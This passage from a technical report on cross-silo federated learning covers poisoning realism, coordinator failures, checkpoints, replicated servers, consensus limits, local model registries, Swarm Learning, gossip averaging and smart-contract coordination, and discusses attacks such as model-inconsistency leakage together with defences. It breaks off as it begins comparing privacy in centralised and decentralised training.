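Shejwalkar and colleagues challenged the view that poisoning was a serious danger in real systems. Earlier studies often assumed that attackers controlled 20–50% of the participants. For Google's keyboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. The researchers, two of whom worked at Google, thought attackers could realistically control at most 0.1% of participants to supply false data and 0.01% to send altered updates.

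Under those conditions, the attacks were much weaker. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging scored 86.6% without an attack, 85.1% with false data and 82.9% with altered updates. With robust rules, the score usually fell by less than one point. Limiting the size of each update worked about as well as the more complicated rules.

The main reason was that the coordinator chose only a few phones per round. One test selected 50 of 34,000 simulated phones at a time. If 0.1% of the phones are dishonest, about one round in 20 includes an attacker. At 0.01%, about one round in 200 does, and honest updates can repair the damage between attacks.

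This does not apply to a group of ten organisations. A single dishonest member is 10% of the group, 100 times the highest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for phones, and it takes part in every round. According to their analysis, one sufficiently large altered update is enough to ruin a model under plain averaging.

They ran a separate test with 50 organisations that all took part in every round, and found that false data had no effect even on plain averaging. But the false data came from a small percentage of the organisations' customers or patients, spread evenly across the organisations or concentrated in a few. The test therefore gives little evidence about a group of ten in which one member has mislabelled all its records. They did not test attacks in which an organisation alters its updates, arguing that contracts and professionally maintained software make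 these unlikely. Those may be good reasons to expect few attacks, but they don't show that a model would withstand one.

More recent work gives small groups little reason to rely on a standard defence. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 attacks and 17 defences on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. It classifies ten of the defences as assuming IID data. The most damaging attacks also differed between the two datasets, so a defence that works on one may not be enough on the other.

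Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) add in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* that studies use such different datasets, data splits and attack settings that their results are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues note that current defences mostly address differences in labels and record counts, while differences in features and data quality are still underexplored. Hospitals with different scanners therefore have little evidence about which rule would stop an attacker without discarding their own data.

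## What fails when the central coordinator fails?

A failing coordinator can stop the training, corrupt the model, expose the organisations' updates or misuse its power over who takes part. People call all four problems a "single point of failure", but they need different remedies, and a backup server solves only the first.

| What fails | What the silos lose | How they would notice | What helps |
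|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Training time, and possibly all progress so far | The server stops responding | Checkpoints, standby servers, replicated servers |
| Integrity | A correct joint model | Often they wouldn't, unless they check the sum or compare their copies | Checks on the averaging, signed hashes, tests at each silo |
| Confidentiality | The secrecy of their updates | Usually they wouldn't, because reading an update changes nothing | Secure aggregation or homomorphic encryption from the start |
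| Control | Their say in who takes part and who gets the model | An excluded silo would know, but secretly passing the model to an outsider leaves no sign | Contracts, joint approval, signed records of decisions |

A standby server may weaken confidentiality. If the coordinator can read individual updates, the standby can too, so an intruder has two machines to attack instead of one.

Members who get on well can easily overlook how much control the coordinator has. In the server-controlled workflows of FLARE, NVIDIA's federated learning software, all clients trust the server with the training process, job management and the final weights. An administrator can also stop one silo's training with a single command, which is useful when a hospital's software malfunctions but could also be used to exclude a competitor.

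### When a server or a silo drops out

A server crash in FLARE interrupts the running job. According to NVIDIA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, someone must then restart the server and submit the job again. Chakraborty and Boudguiga warn that a dishonest silo could also cause an outage by flooding the server with requests.

Losing a silo is less serious than losing the server. The server removes a silo after ten minutes without a heartbeat, a short message that shows the silo is still running. The silo can rejoin later and pick up the current joint model. But the server does not start the next round until it has a minimum number of updates, so if too few silos are left, they have to wait.

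NVIDIA FLARE's FedAvg sets no time limit on local training by default. A silo whose training freezes while it still sends heartbeats could therefore hold up everyone else indefinitely, if the round needs its update. Lowering the minimum number of updates per round avoids this but can exclude slow silos. In FLARE's "scatter and gather" workflow, the server waits ten seconds after reaching the minimum, then averages the updates and discards any that arrive later. With ten hospitals and a minimum of nine, a hospital with slow computers could miss every round, and the joint model would never learn from its patients' data.

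Flower, another framework, keeps the server's state in memory by default. Flower's *Persist the State of the SuperLink* explains how to save this state to a database file so that it survives a restart. Before the real training begins, a consortium should deliberately stop its server to find out what it would lose.

### Checkpoints and standby servers

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the training state, usually from the end of a round. After a crash, the server loads the latest one and repeats only the interrupted round. *Flotilla* (2025) describes a test in which researchers killed the server after every five rounds and restarted it on the same machine or a second one. Starting the server program took about 750 milliseconds, and restoring its state took another 75. Accuracy changed over the course of training in much the same way as it did without failures. For hospitals, noticing the crash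 and repeating the local training would probably take far longer than the restart.

A checkpoint on the server's own disk is unusable if the disk fails. A FLARE server may also get stuck trying to restore a corrupted checkpoint. It is therefore safer to keep several checkpoints in different places.

A *standby* server can take over without a manual restart. FLARE offered this from June 2022, according to NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.1*. One server was active and the others waited. Every server and silo contacted a separate service, the Overseer, every five seconds. If the active server missed several consecutive heartbeats, the Overseer named a replacement. The silos then abandoned their current task and logged in to the new server, which loaded the latest checkpoint from shared storage. NVIDIA's *High Availability and Server Failover* warns that some updates could be missing after the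 changeover, and leaves users to handle this when averaging.

If the Overseer failed, training continued on the current server, but the system could not switch servers automatically. The same document states that at most one server is active at any moment, but its rules seem to allow two. A server that cannot reach the Overseer stays active, and silos that cannot reach the Overseer keep using their current server. A network fault that cut off both from the Overseer could leave two servers training separate versions of the model.

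NVIDIA has since removed the feature, according to *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0*. Flower has a newer alternative in preview, where a load balancer passes each request to one of several identical servers that share a database. Losing one server then matters little, but the load balancer and database become critical and need their own backups.

Silos also need a rule for messages that are interrupted when the coordinator fails. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a system that collects statistics from many devices, where each device resends its report until the server confirms receiving it. If silos do the same, the server has to recognise repeats so that it doesn't count a hospital twice.

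### Replicated logs and leader election

A more reliable design uses several servers that each keep a copy of the same *log*, an ordered list of events such as "received hospital B's update for round 12". One server, the leader, adds the entries. An entry becomes final only when more than half of the servers have stored it.

If the leader stops responding, the other servers elect a new one, which also needs votes from more than half of all the servers. Any two majorities share at least one server, so for each final entry, at least one voter has it in its log. Servers do not vote for a candidate whose log is less up to date than their own, so the new leader has every final entry. The majority rule also fixes the problem in the Overseer design, because two separated groups of servers cannot both contain a majority.

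A group of 2f + 1 servers can survive f crashes, so surviving one crash requires at least three servers. *DIST-FL* (2026) tested nine replicated servers that average updates inside trusted hardware. When four servers other than the leader crashed, the accuracy curve hardly changed. A leader crash caused a short delay, and training stopped only when more servers had crashed than the group could tolerate.

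If each server is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, a single server is available 99% of the time, and at least two out of three are available 99.97% of the time. Real failures are not independent. One power cut can stop every server in a building, so the servers should be at different sites.

This kind of replication does not make the result correct. If a malicious leader calculates the wrong average, the other servers copy it. Protocols that tolerate f malicious servers generally need at least 3f + 1 servers in total. Some designs elect the aggregator from among the silos or record the rounds on a blockchain.

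### Splitting the coordinator's duties

Several parties can divide the coordinator's work of averaging updates, admitting members, issuing keys and deciding who gets the model. For example, a hospital association could admit members, a cloud company could add up encrypted updates, and the hospitals could vote on each release.

FLARE 2.8.0 makes part of this split easier by letting each participant create and keep its own private key, while a project administrator only approves the matching certificate. Under the older method, which is still available, a central party can generate everyone's keys, and anyone with a copy of a hospital's key can impersonate that hospital. Even with the new method, the administrator could approve a hospital that doesn't exist.

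*Auditable Session Admission for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2026) describes a system that gives each silo a signed token for a training session and requires it to prove with every request that it holds the matching key. The system also records each decision about who may take part in a form that auditors can check. An excluded bank could use that record to show what had happened, but it would need a contract to get back in.

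The silos can check the averaging themselves. Liao and colleagues propose a method in which the silos turn a hash of the coordinator's result into a list of random numbers. A *hash* is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. If the model has two weights and the list is (2, 3), each silo multiplies the first number in its own contribution by 2 and the second by 3, then adds the products.

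| | Contribution | Check value |
|---|---|---|
| Silo A | (5, 1) | 2 × 5 + 3 × 1 = 13 |
| Silo B | (7, 2) | 2 × 7 + 3 × 2 = 20 |
| Silo C | (3, 4) | 2 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 18 |
| Sum | (15, 7) | 51 |

The correct sum gives 2 × 15 + 3 × 7 = 51, which matches. If the coordinator returned (16, 7), the check would give 53. A false answer of (18, 5) would pass with this particular list, but the coordinator has no access to the list until it has fixed its answer. The check values are single numbers, so they add little traffic even for a large model. The check does not protect against a silo that helps the coordinator by sending a false value.

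Splitting the duties can reduce availability. If training needs three parties at once and each is available 99% of the time, all three are available only 97% of the time. Splitting the duties also makes the arrangement harder to explain. Some of the people Kuo and colleagues interviewed saw a central coordinator as a way to establish trust.

### Local model registries

Gorkhali and Shrestha (2026), in *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare*, recommend that the coordinator keep a registry of the participants, software version, privacy settings, test results and approval for every round. *Federated Learning on the American Science Cloud using APPFL* (2026) likewise has the server keep the authoritative model, with a history that users can add to but not alter. A central history is convenient, but the silos could lose it if the coordinator fails, and a dishonest operator might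 falsify it.

One remedy is to keep a second copy of each record elsewhere. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which describes training large language models on a single system, stores each record both in a central registry and next to the model file, so the history stays readable if the registry is down.

The term "local model registry" has no standard definition. Here it means a silo's own record of the model versions it received, trained and sent. The table shows two entries that hospital A might make for round 40.

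| Field | Joint model received | Update sent |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Joint 40 | A-40 |
| Parent version | Joint 39 | Joint 39 |
| Hash | b52d… | 19f0… |
| Signature | The coordinator's | Hospital A's |
| Training settings | FedAvg, hospitals A, B and C | Learning rate, local passes, software version, noise |
| Data snapshot reference | None | Patient extract of 1 March |
| Evaluation | AUROC 0.81 on A's test patients | AUROC 0.80 on the same patients |
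| Approval | Accepted for further training | Data manager allowed sending |

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular private key approved the exact content signed. If that content includes the parent version's hash, nobody can replace an old version without breaking its link to the next one.

The data reference matters because a model can get worse for reasons outside itself. Gorkhali and Shrestha give the example of a hospital that changes how it prepares its data. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) calls for automatic links between approvals, software versions, runs and results. It classes a study as only partly traceable if someone has to match the logs by hand.

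### Recovering after round 40

Suppose the coordinator finishes round 40 and sends the new joint model to hospitals A and B. The coordinator's disks then fail before hospital C receives the model, and the checkpoints are lost.

| Hospital | Hash of joint model 39 | Hash of joint model 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7c1e… | b52d… |
| B | 7c1e… | b52d… |
| C | 7c1e… | Not received |

The hospitals can recover as follows:

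1. Each hospital stops training and sends the others a signed list of its versions and hashes.
2. They look for the latest version that all three hold with the same hash, which is joint model 39.
3. They agree on a new coordinator and give it a copy of that model.
4. The new coordinator sends joint model 39 to everyone, and each hospital checks the hash before training.
5. They repeat round 40 and label the result "40b", so that nobody confuses it with the abandoned version.

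The hospitals lose one round instead of 40. They could avoid that loss too if A passed joint model 40 to C. But C should accept the model only if it carries the old coordinator's valid signature, since A and B could otherwise substitute their own model.

With FedAvg, a new coordinator needs only the model weights to continue. With FedAdam, it also needs the old coordinator's running averages, which restart from zero unless the organisations have copies. With SCAFFOLD, it can rebuild its average from the estimates that the organisations store. If the organisations use differential privacy, they must still count the abandoned round towards ε, because the old coordinator received that round's updates.

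Storage is not usually a problem. For a model with 16.4 million weights, 40 versions take up about 2.6 GB.

### Exposing a coordinator that sent different models

A registry can also reveal an attack on secure aggregation. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a malicious coordinator can isolate one silo's update without breaking the encryption. The coordinator sends the real model to its target and an altered model, whose gradients are always zero, to everyone else.

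In the earlier example with masks, A, B and C had updates of 5, 7 and 3. If A and B receive the altered model, their updates both become 0. The masks cancel as usual, and the coordinator gets 0 + 0 + 3 = 3, which is C's update. The attack works for any number of silos.

Hospitals A and B might notice that all their gradients were zero. A second version of the attack is much harder to spot because it suppresses the gradients of as few as two weights. The attacker can then use the target's gradients for those weights to tell whether a chosen image was in the target's batch. In tests on small images, this method was about 99% accurate for batches of up to 128.

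Both versions require different silos to receive different models, so the hashes differ:

| Hospital | Hash of joint model 41 | Coordinator's signature |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60f1… | Valid |
| B | 60f1… | Valid |
| C | d3a8… | Valid |

The silos should compare signed hashes before they send their updates, as Pasquini and colleagues suggest. Comparing them later would still expose the coordinator, but only after C's update had leaked. The coordinator's signatures on two different models with the same version number are strong evidence against it. Without signatures, a hospital could invent a hash and falsely accuse the coordinator.

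The silos must sign their own hashes too, because the coordinator could otherwise alter the messages it passes between them. They also need to get one another's public keys from a source the coordinator does not control, such as an annex to their contract. The comparison adds an exchange of messages, but this is a minor burden for ten organisations.

*Flamingo* (2023) avoids the extra exchange by using the model's hash to generate the masks. If two silos received different models, their masks do not cancel and the coordinator gets a meaningless total. This protects the update, but the silos still need their registries to find out which silo received which model.

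Hashes can also differ by design. Clustered training sends different models to different groups, so silos should compare hashes only within their own group.

### What a registry cannot prove

Matching hashes show that every silo received the same model, but a coordinator can pass this check by sending the same maliciously altered weights to all of them. To guard against this, the silos would have to inspect the weights before training, or use encryption that hides even the sum from the coordinator.

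Signatures prove where a model came from, but not whether it is good. A hospital that trained on wrong labels can still sign its update correctly. If the joint model gets worse, the silos can use the evaluation scores to help find the last good version, but the scores won't reveal a backdoor. Going back to that version also discards what the honest silos have contributed since.

A registry can create a privacy risk. An intruder who copies 40 rounds of stored updates has 40 chances to reconstruct patients' records, even if secure aggregation hid every update from the coordinator. Recovery requires only the joint models, so a hospital can delete each update after the round is complete and keep only the update's hash. Old joint models also need protection, because an attacker can use them to test whether a patient's record was in the training data. Evaluation scores and data references can stay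 inside the hospital, since the other hospitals need only the version numbers, hashes and signatures.

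## How can the participants combine their models without a central server?

The participants can elect one of themselves to average the models, exchange models directly with a few neighbours, or let a program on a shared ledger run the training rounds. For a small group, none of these is clearly better than a coordinator with good backups. They mainly change who controls the training and who has to keep which machines running.

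### Taking turns as aggregator

The simplest way to replace a coordinator is for the participants to take turns in the role. Hospital A collects and averages the models in round 1, hospital B in round 2, and so on. The arithmetic is the same as in FedAvg, so accuracy, drift and the number of rounds don't change. This differs from the "cyclic" training described earlier, which never averages models.

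A rota stalls if the hospital whose turn it is goes offline, so the others need a way to agree on a replacement. *Raft Protocol for Fault Tolerance and Self-Recovery in Federated Learning* (2024) proposes copying the training state to every participant so any of them can take over. Raft implements the majority voting and shared log described in the previous section.

If the members take turns as aggregator, a dishonest member will sometimes hold that role. In a group of ten equal silos, such a member normally contributes a tenth of the average, but in every tenth round it could replace the joint model with anything it liked. Robust aggregation would not help, because the dishonest member would be the one applying the rule. The others could still detect a wrong sum with the check values described earlier.

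### Swarm Learning

Swarm Learning is the best-known system with an elected aggregator. Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues (2021), in *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning*, introduced it as a way for hospitals to train together without a central custodian. The technology company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) supplies the software. It works as follows:

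1. A new member registers through a blockchain and receives the current model.
2. Every member trains on its own data for a set number of batches.
3. The system elects one member as leader.
4. The leader collects the models, averages them and returns the result to everyone.

A *blockchain* is a replicated log in which each block of entries contains the hash of the block before it, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. Swarm Learning uses a *permissioned* blockchain, in which only approved members can take part.

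The blockchain handles registration, leader elections and the record of training progress. Its main purpose, according to HPE's *Frequently asked questions*, is to give all the nodes a consistent view of the system's state. The user guide for ODELIA, a project that uses Swarm Learning, notes that the blockchain does not store the models. The members send their models directly to the leader, which averages them on its own machine. The software does not preserve the blockchain by default, so a consortium that wants to audit its training later must set up permanent storage for it.

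Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues tested the system on measurements of gene activity in more than 16,400 blood samples from 127 clinical studies, and on more than 95,000 chest X-rays. The models had to recognise leukaemia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 or signs of lung disease. The researchers divided the data among 3 to 32 silos, and the proportions of patients and healthy people often differed greatly between silos.

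The joint model generally beat the models that silos trained alone and performed nearly as well as a model trained on pooled data. In one test, six medical centres each contributed COVID-19 data. Models from individual centres could not reliably classify samples from the other centres, but the joint model could. When the researchers split the tuberculosis data among six silos instead of three, the local models got worse but the joint model did not.

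These results are good evidence for averaging models but provide little evidence about the effect of removing the server, because the main comparisons were with local-only and pooled training. FedAvg with a coordinator would do the same arithmetic and should reach the same accuracy. All the silos were also simulated on two HPE servers, so the tests did not involve real hospital networks or their failures.

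The weighted average printed in the paper also contains an extra division by the number of silos. For the three hospitals in the first section, this would give a joint weight of 0.79 instead of 2.37. This is probably a misprint, since shrinking every weight to a third in each round would ruin the model.

### What independent tests found

Han, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested the software independently in *Demystifying Swarm Learning*. They divided three datasets at random among three or four members, so the data were IID.

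| Task | Pooled training (%) | Members alone (%) | Swarm Learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 88.5 | 87.6–87.8 | 90.9 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 93.5 | 88.6–89.2 | 93.0 |
| Film reviews | 89.4 | 84.5–85.4 | 88.8 |

The blockchain used very little bandwidth and processing power. In a run with eight members, each of the two blockchain nodes received and sent at most 51 MB and used no more than 12% of one processor core. The members exchanging models each sent between 8.8 and 51.1 GB.

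One member sent 51.1 GB of traffic, while no other sent more than 14.9 GB. Han and colleagues suspect that the system elected this member as leader far more often than the others, but they could not check because HPE has not published the election code. A member with so much traffic pays more for its network connection and is an obvious target for an attacker. Choosing the leader by rota would avoid this imbalance.

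Han and colleagues also planned to test what happens when members leave and rejoin at random, but they had to abandon the test. When they cut a member's connection, its software retried a few times, then shut down and deleted its container, along with the model it had learned. They then had to wait at least 30 minutes for the old licence to expire before they could start a replacement. Their tests therefore did not measure resilience, which is supposed to be the system's main advantage.

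According to HPE, training continues after a dropout if enough members remain, and a returning member picks up the latest model. The consortium sets the minimum number of members, and training pauses until at least that many are available. As with replicated servers, setting the minimum above half the membership prevents two groups that lose contact with each other from training different models.

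### Averaging with neighbours

In *gossip averaging*, each silo exchanges models with a few neighbours and averages theirs with its own. Repeated exchanges gradually spread every silo's contribution through the network, without any silo collecting all the models.

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, analysed a method that combines this with training. In each step, silo i updates its weights x_i as follows:

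new x_i = Σ W_ij x_j − η g_i

Here g_i is silo i's own gradient, calculated before the exchange, and η is the learning rate. The number W_ij is the weight that silo i gives to silo j's model, and it is zero if the two are not connected. Together these numbers form the *mixing matrix*. For four silos in a ring, where each gives a third to itself and a third to each neighbour, it is:

| | From A | From B | From C | From D |
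|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| D | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Each row of the mixing matrix adds up to 1, so every silo computes a weighted average. Each column adds up to 1 too, so every silo has the same total influence and mixing does not change the average model across silos. To give a large hospital more weight, each silo can multiply its gradient by its share of the records times the number of silos.

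Suppose the silos pause training and only exchange a single weight, starting from 0, 4, 8 and 12. The average is 6.

| | A | B | C | D | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| After one exchange | 5.33 | 4 | 8 | 6.67 | 4 |
| After two exchanges | 5.33 | 5.78 | 6.22 | 6.67 | 1.33 |

Silo A, for example, computes (0 + 4 + 12)/3 = 5.33. Each exchange reduces the spread of the four values to a third of what it was, and they all approach 6.

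Larger rings take much longer, because information moves only one place per exchange. The most persistent disagreement is one that varies gradually around the ring, so that neighbours look alike and distant silos do not. In a ring of n silos, one exchange multiplies it by

λ = 1/3 + (2/3) cos(2π/n)

| Silos in the ring | Share left after one exchange (λ) | Exchanges needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
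| 4 | 0.333 | Fewer than 1 |
| 10 | 0.873 | About 5 |
| 20 | 0.967 | About 21 |
| 50 | 0.995 | About 132 |

A ring is attractive because no machine gets overloaded. A coordinator for ten silos receives ten models per round and sends ten back, while a ring member only receives two and sends two. Lian and colleagues found that their method was up to ten times as fast as centralised training when connections were slow, with similar accuracy per pass through the data. On fast connections, there was little difference. They ran their experiments on as many as 112 processors, all in computing clusters. Hospitals usually train for much longer between exchanges, so an overloaded server is less of a problem for them.

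A small group does not need a ring. If each of ten silos sends its model to the other nine and weights all ten models by a tenth, every silo has the exact average after one exchange. For the model with 16.4 million weights from earlier examples, each silo would send nine copies, or about 590 MB per round, which many hospitals could manage.

### Why differing data slow gossip down

Exchanges remove disagreement, but drift puts it back during local training, and a sparse network may not average it out quickly enough.

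Suppose twenty silos in a ring train a single weight with a learning rate of 0.1. Ten have their lowest loss when the weight is 0 and ten when it is 10. All twenty loss curves have a curvature of 1, so the joint optimum is 5. The result depends heavily on how the silos are arranged around the ring.

| Arrangement | Where silos with optimum 0 settle | Where silos with optimum 10 settle |
|---|---|---|
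| Alternating around the ring | 4.65 | 5.35 |
| Two blocks of ten | 0.67 to 3.69 | 6.31 to 9.33 |

In the alternating ring, every silo has two neighbours of the other kind and ends up close to 5. When the silos are arranged in blocks, those in the middle of each block mostly receive models from silos like themselves and hardly benefit from the other half of the ring. The average over all twenty silos is exactly 5 in both cases, so a final round of full averaging would fix the problem in this example. It might not if the curvatures were unequal, because the average could then be wrong.

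The theory points the same way. Lian and colleagues' upper bound on the training error contains a term proportional to

η² n ζ²/(1 − λ)²

where ζ measures how much the silos' gradients differ. For the same learning rate and ζ, this term is about 2,000 times larger in a ring of twenty than in a ring of four. A smaller learning rate reduces it but slows training down.

For a ring, Lian and colleagues also proved that adding silos speeds up training in proportion to their number, but only if training is long enough. When silos hold different data, the number of steps needed for this guarantee grows with the thirteenth power of the number of silos, so doubling the group requires about 8,000 times as many steps. They think the bound can probably be improved, and their experiments needed far fewer steps.

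### Choosing the network's links

A silo benefits most from neighbours whose data differ from its own, so the system can look for such neighbours during training. *Dynamic Topology Optimization for Non-IID Data in Decentralized Learning* (Cox, Ioannou and Decouchant, 2026) proposes Morph, a method in which each silo compares models and requests those least like its own. For silos it has not yet heard from, it estimates the similarity from its neighbours' reports. Each silo also picks some partners at random, because choosing partners only by difference could split the network into separate groups.

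The experiments simulated 50 and 100 silos on two servers, using CIFAR-10 photographs with classes spread very unevenly across the silos (Dirichlet parameter 0.1) and handwriting split by writer. The table shows accuracy in percent. On CIFAR-10, each silo had about three links, except in the fully connected network.

| Network | CIFAR-10, 50 silos | CIFAR-10, 100 silos | Handwriting, 50 silos | Handwriting, 100 silos |
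|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone connected | 69.5 | 69.3 | 64.5 | 62.0 |
| Fixed links | 62.5 | 61.5 | 57.5 | 55.5 |
| New random links each round | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.0 | 57.4 |
| Morph | 69.0 | 68.9 | 62.0 | 60.0 |

Random links did badly partly because each silo chose where to send its model, so some silos received none. With three links each, about 14 of the 100 silos received no models in an average round. Morph avoids this by letting each silo choose which silos it receives models from.

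Adding links can work as well as choosing them carefully. On CIFAR-10 with 100 silos, the network with fixed links scored 69.5% when each silo had seven links instead of three, the same as Morph with seven. Its score fell to 68.0% with fourteen links. A group of ten can link every silo to every other, so Morph is more useful for groups near the upper end of the range considered here.

*FIRMA* (Hedjam, 2026) keeps the ring but orders it so that neighbours have different classes. The full method beat FedAvg in all 12 tests with strongly skewed labels, by up to 20.7 points on CIFAR-10. However, each silo also keeps its own final layers, as in FedPer, which helps with skewed labels even with a central server. The comparison with FedAvg therefore does not show how much the ring order contributed.

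### Letting a smart contract run the rounds

A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain. All the computers that maintain the blockchain run it and must agree on the result, so no single member can change its rules. Ferretti, Cassano and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized coordination for resilient federated learning*, use one to organise training on a permissioned blockchain. A round works as follows:

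1. Each silo trains, encrypts its model for the current aggregator and uploads it to IPFS, a file-storage network that finds files by their hash.
2. The silo registers the hash with the smart contract.
3. The aggregator downloads the models, checks them against the registered hashes and averages them.
4. It encrypts and uploads the result, and registers that hash too.
5. The silos download the new model, check its hash and start the next round.

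The models stay off the blockchain because every computer that maintains the blockchain stores a full copy of it. With ten silos and 100 rounds, updates of 66 MB would take up 66 GB on each one. *ChainLearn* (2026), a design for hospitals, also keeps training off the blockchain and records only short numerical summaries there. The contract uses these summaries to set how much each hospital's model counts in a combined prediction.

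A smart contract cannot run on its own when a deadline passes, so silos that are still online must report that time has run out. Once enough of them do, the round continues without the missing models. If enough silos report that the aggregator has failed, the contract picks another. The new aggregator cannot read models encrypted for the old one, so the silos would have to encrypt and upload theirs again.

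Ferretti and colleagues simulated 30 silos that failed at random and compared three ways to choose the replacement. Taking turns finished training soonest when all silos were equally reliable. Choosing the silo that had been online longest was slowest in that case, but it did pick the reliable silos when reliability varied. Choosing the silo that had served most often concentrated the role in a few silos. They concluded that taking turns generally works well.

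They also measured how long it took to upload 10 KB per silo. They do not state the unit, but the times appear to be in seconds.

| Silos uploading | Own storage node | Public storage service | Failed uploads on the public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 9.49 | 0% |
| 20 | 0.20 | 8.48 | 5.2% |
| 50 | 0.57 | 9.86 | 0.4% |
| 80 | 3.64 | 7.85 | 0% |

A 10 KB file holds only about 2,500 weights, and a 66 MB update is over 6,000 times bigger, so these times are a poor guide to larger models. The contract did the same amount of work to register an update regardless of the number of silos. Members would pay for that work on a public blockchain, but Ferretti and colleagues assume a permissioned one without fees.

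In a separate test on brain scans divided evenly among ten silos, FedAvg scored 96%, FedProx 98% and training on the pooled data 99%. As with Swarm Learning, these scores reflect the averaging method, not the blockchain.

The contract can enforce who acts and when, but it never receives the models, so an aggregator could calculate a false average, upload it and register a valid hash. The other silos could not recalculate the average either, because only the aggregator can decrypt their models. Ferretti and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the contract prevents anyone, including the aggregator, from deviating from the protocol.

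### How many members can fail or lie

Elected aggregators and smart contracts both depend on *consensus*, a way for the members to agree on one sequence of events. As with replicated servers, consensus requires at least 2f + 1 members to survive f crashes and, on a network that may delay messages, at least 3f + 1 to survive f dishonest members.

The protocol cannot wait for all n members if f of them may be unavailable, so it has to decide after hearing from n − f. Any two groups of that size share at least n − 2f members. If members only crash, one shared member is enough, so n must be at least 2f + 1. If f members may lie, the two groups must share at least f + 1 members to ensure that one of them is honest, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

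| Members | Crashes it can survive | Dishonest members it can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 |

Three silos cannot tolerate any dishonest member. Suppose silos A and B lose contact with each other and silo C is dishonest. C votes with A for one joint model and with B for another. Each pair is a majority of three, so both models become final. Signatures will expose C once A and B can compare the votes they received, but by then they have trained on different models. With four members, one of them dishonest, a decision takes three votes, and any two groups of three share at least one honest member, who will not vote for both models.

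The table shows the best that any protocol can do. Raft handles only crashes, so a group of ten that uses it has no protection against even one dishonest voter. Ferretti and colleagues' fault model also leaves out dishonest silos, since it assumes that silos either work correctly or stop.

Their system also needs a threshold for how many silos must report a failure before it replaces an aggregator. If three of ten silos may be dishonest, the threshold should be at least four, so that those three cannot remove an honest aggregator by themselves, and at most seven, so that the honest silos can replace a failed one without their help.

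The silos can agree on what they combined even if some of their contributions are dishonest. Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues write that the blockchain gives robust protection against dishonest participants. It can keep strangers out and show that someone altered a record, but it records a false update from an approved member like any other update.

In one test, for example, Han and colleagues gave one member film reviews, half of them mislabelled. The joint model scored 79.6%, worse than the 83–84% that honest members reached alone, although the blockchain was working normally. With the larger image datasets, the same kind of error did little harm.

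### Compared with a replicated coordinator

The natural alternative is the replicated coordinator from the previous section. The table compares the designs for ten silos. A transfer is one full model sent from one machine to another.

| | Replicated coordinator | Elected aggregator | Averaging with neighbours | Smart contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model transfers per round | 20, plus copies between servers | 18 | 20 in a ring, 90 if everyone is connected | Up to 36, because models pass through storage |
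| Rounds needed | As in FedAvg | As in FedAvg | More in a sparse network | As in FedAvg |
| Extra delay | A short pause if the leader fails | The same | The slowest neighbour holds up each exchange | Uploads, downloads and deadlines |
| What each silo must run | Training software | Also aggregation and usually consensus software | Also direct connections to its neighbours | Also access to the blockchain and storage |
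| Who can falsify the average | The leading server | The current aggregator | Each silo, in what it passes on | The current aggregator |

Spreading the work across ten silos can make a shutdown from independent failures very unlikely. If each silo is offline 1% of the time, five or more are offline at once only about one 40-millionth of the time. But a faulty software release could stop all ten together, because they all run the same software. HPE requires every Swarm Learning member to use the same training program and settings.

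Some central parts also remain in systems that their designers call decentralised. Swarm Learning typically has one licence server, and a member needs a licence to start. One particular blockchain node must start first, although it has no special role afterwards. In Ferretti and colleagues' system, a single administrator admits the members and sets the number of failure reports needed. If too many silos fail at once, someone outside the protocol has to intervene.

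Whoever controls membership can control the outcome. An administrator who admits four fictitious hospitals to a group of six has four votes out of ten, and no protocol can withstand more than three dishonest members in a group that size. A better rule requires several existing members to approve each new one.

Silos also have to agree on things that no protocol specifies. *SwarmMAP*, which uses Swarm Learning to identify cell types, prepares each study's data separately but still needs a common list of genes drawn from all the studies.

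*Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (2026) gives the practical case for keeping a central hub. The hub is a single point of failure and gives one institution a privileged role, but it provides one place to record each site's approvals and one view of all the sites, which differ in staffing and time zone. A small hospital also has less to set up because it does not need to take part in a consensus protocol.

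That argument is convincing when the members can agree on a host. When they cannot, as may happen with competing banks, they can take turns as aggregator and replace one that fails by majority vote, which removes the permanent coordinator with little extra overhead. A blockchain adds a shared history that no single member can rewrite, but signed entries in each silo's local model registry provide much of the same evidence with less software to maintain.

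## Does removing the central server make the data safer?

Removing the central server does not by itself make the data safer. It takes away the one party that reads every update, but the organisations then receive one another's models and can sometimes work out updates that nobody sent them. In a small group, secure aggregation matters more than whether there is a server.

### Why fewer messages might mean more privacy

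In plain FedAvg, the coordinator reads every update. In gossip learning, a silo receives models only from its neighbours, so no single party sees everything. Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, turned this argument into a proof. They measured how much one curious party learns about another silo's gradient in a single exchange, assuming independent, normally distributed gradients. From most to least leakage, the ranking is:

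1. A coordinator that reads every update
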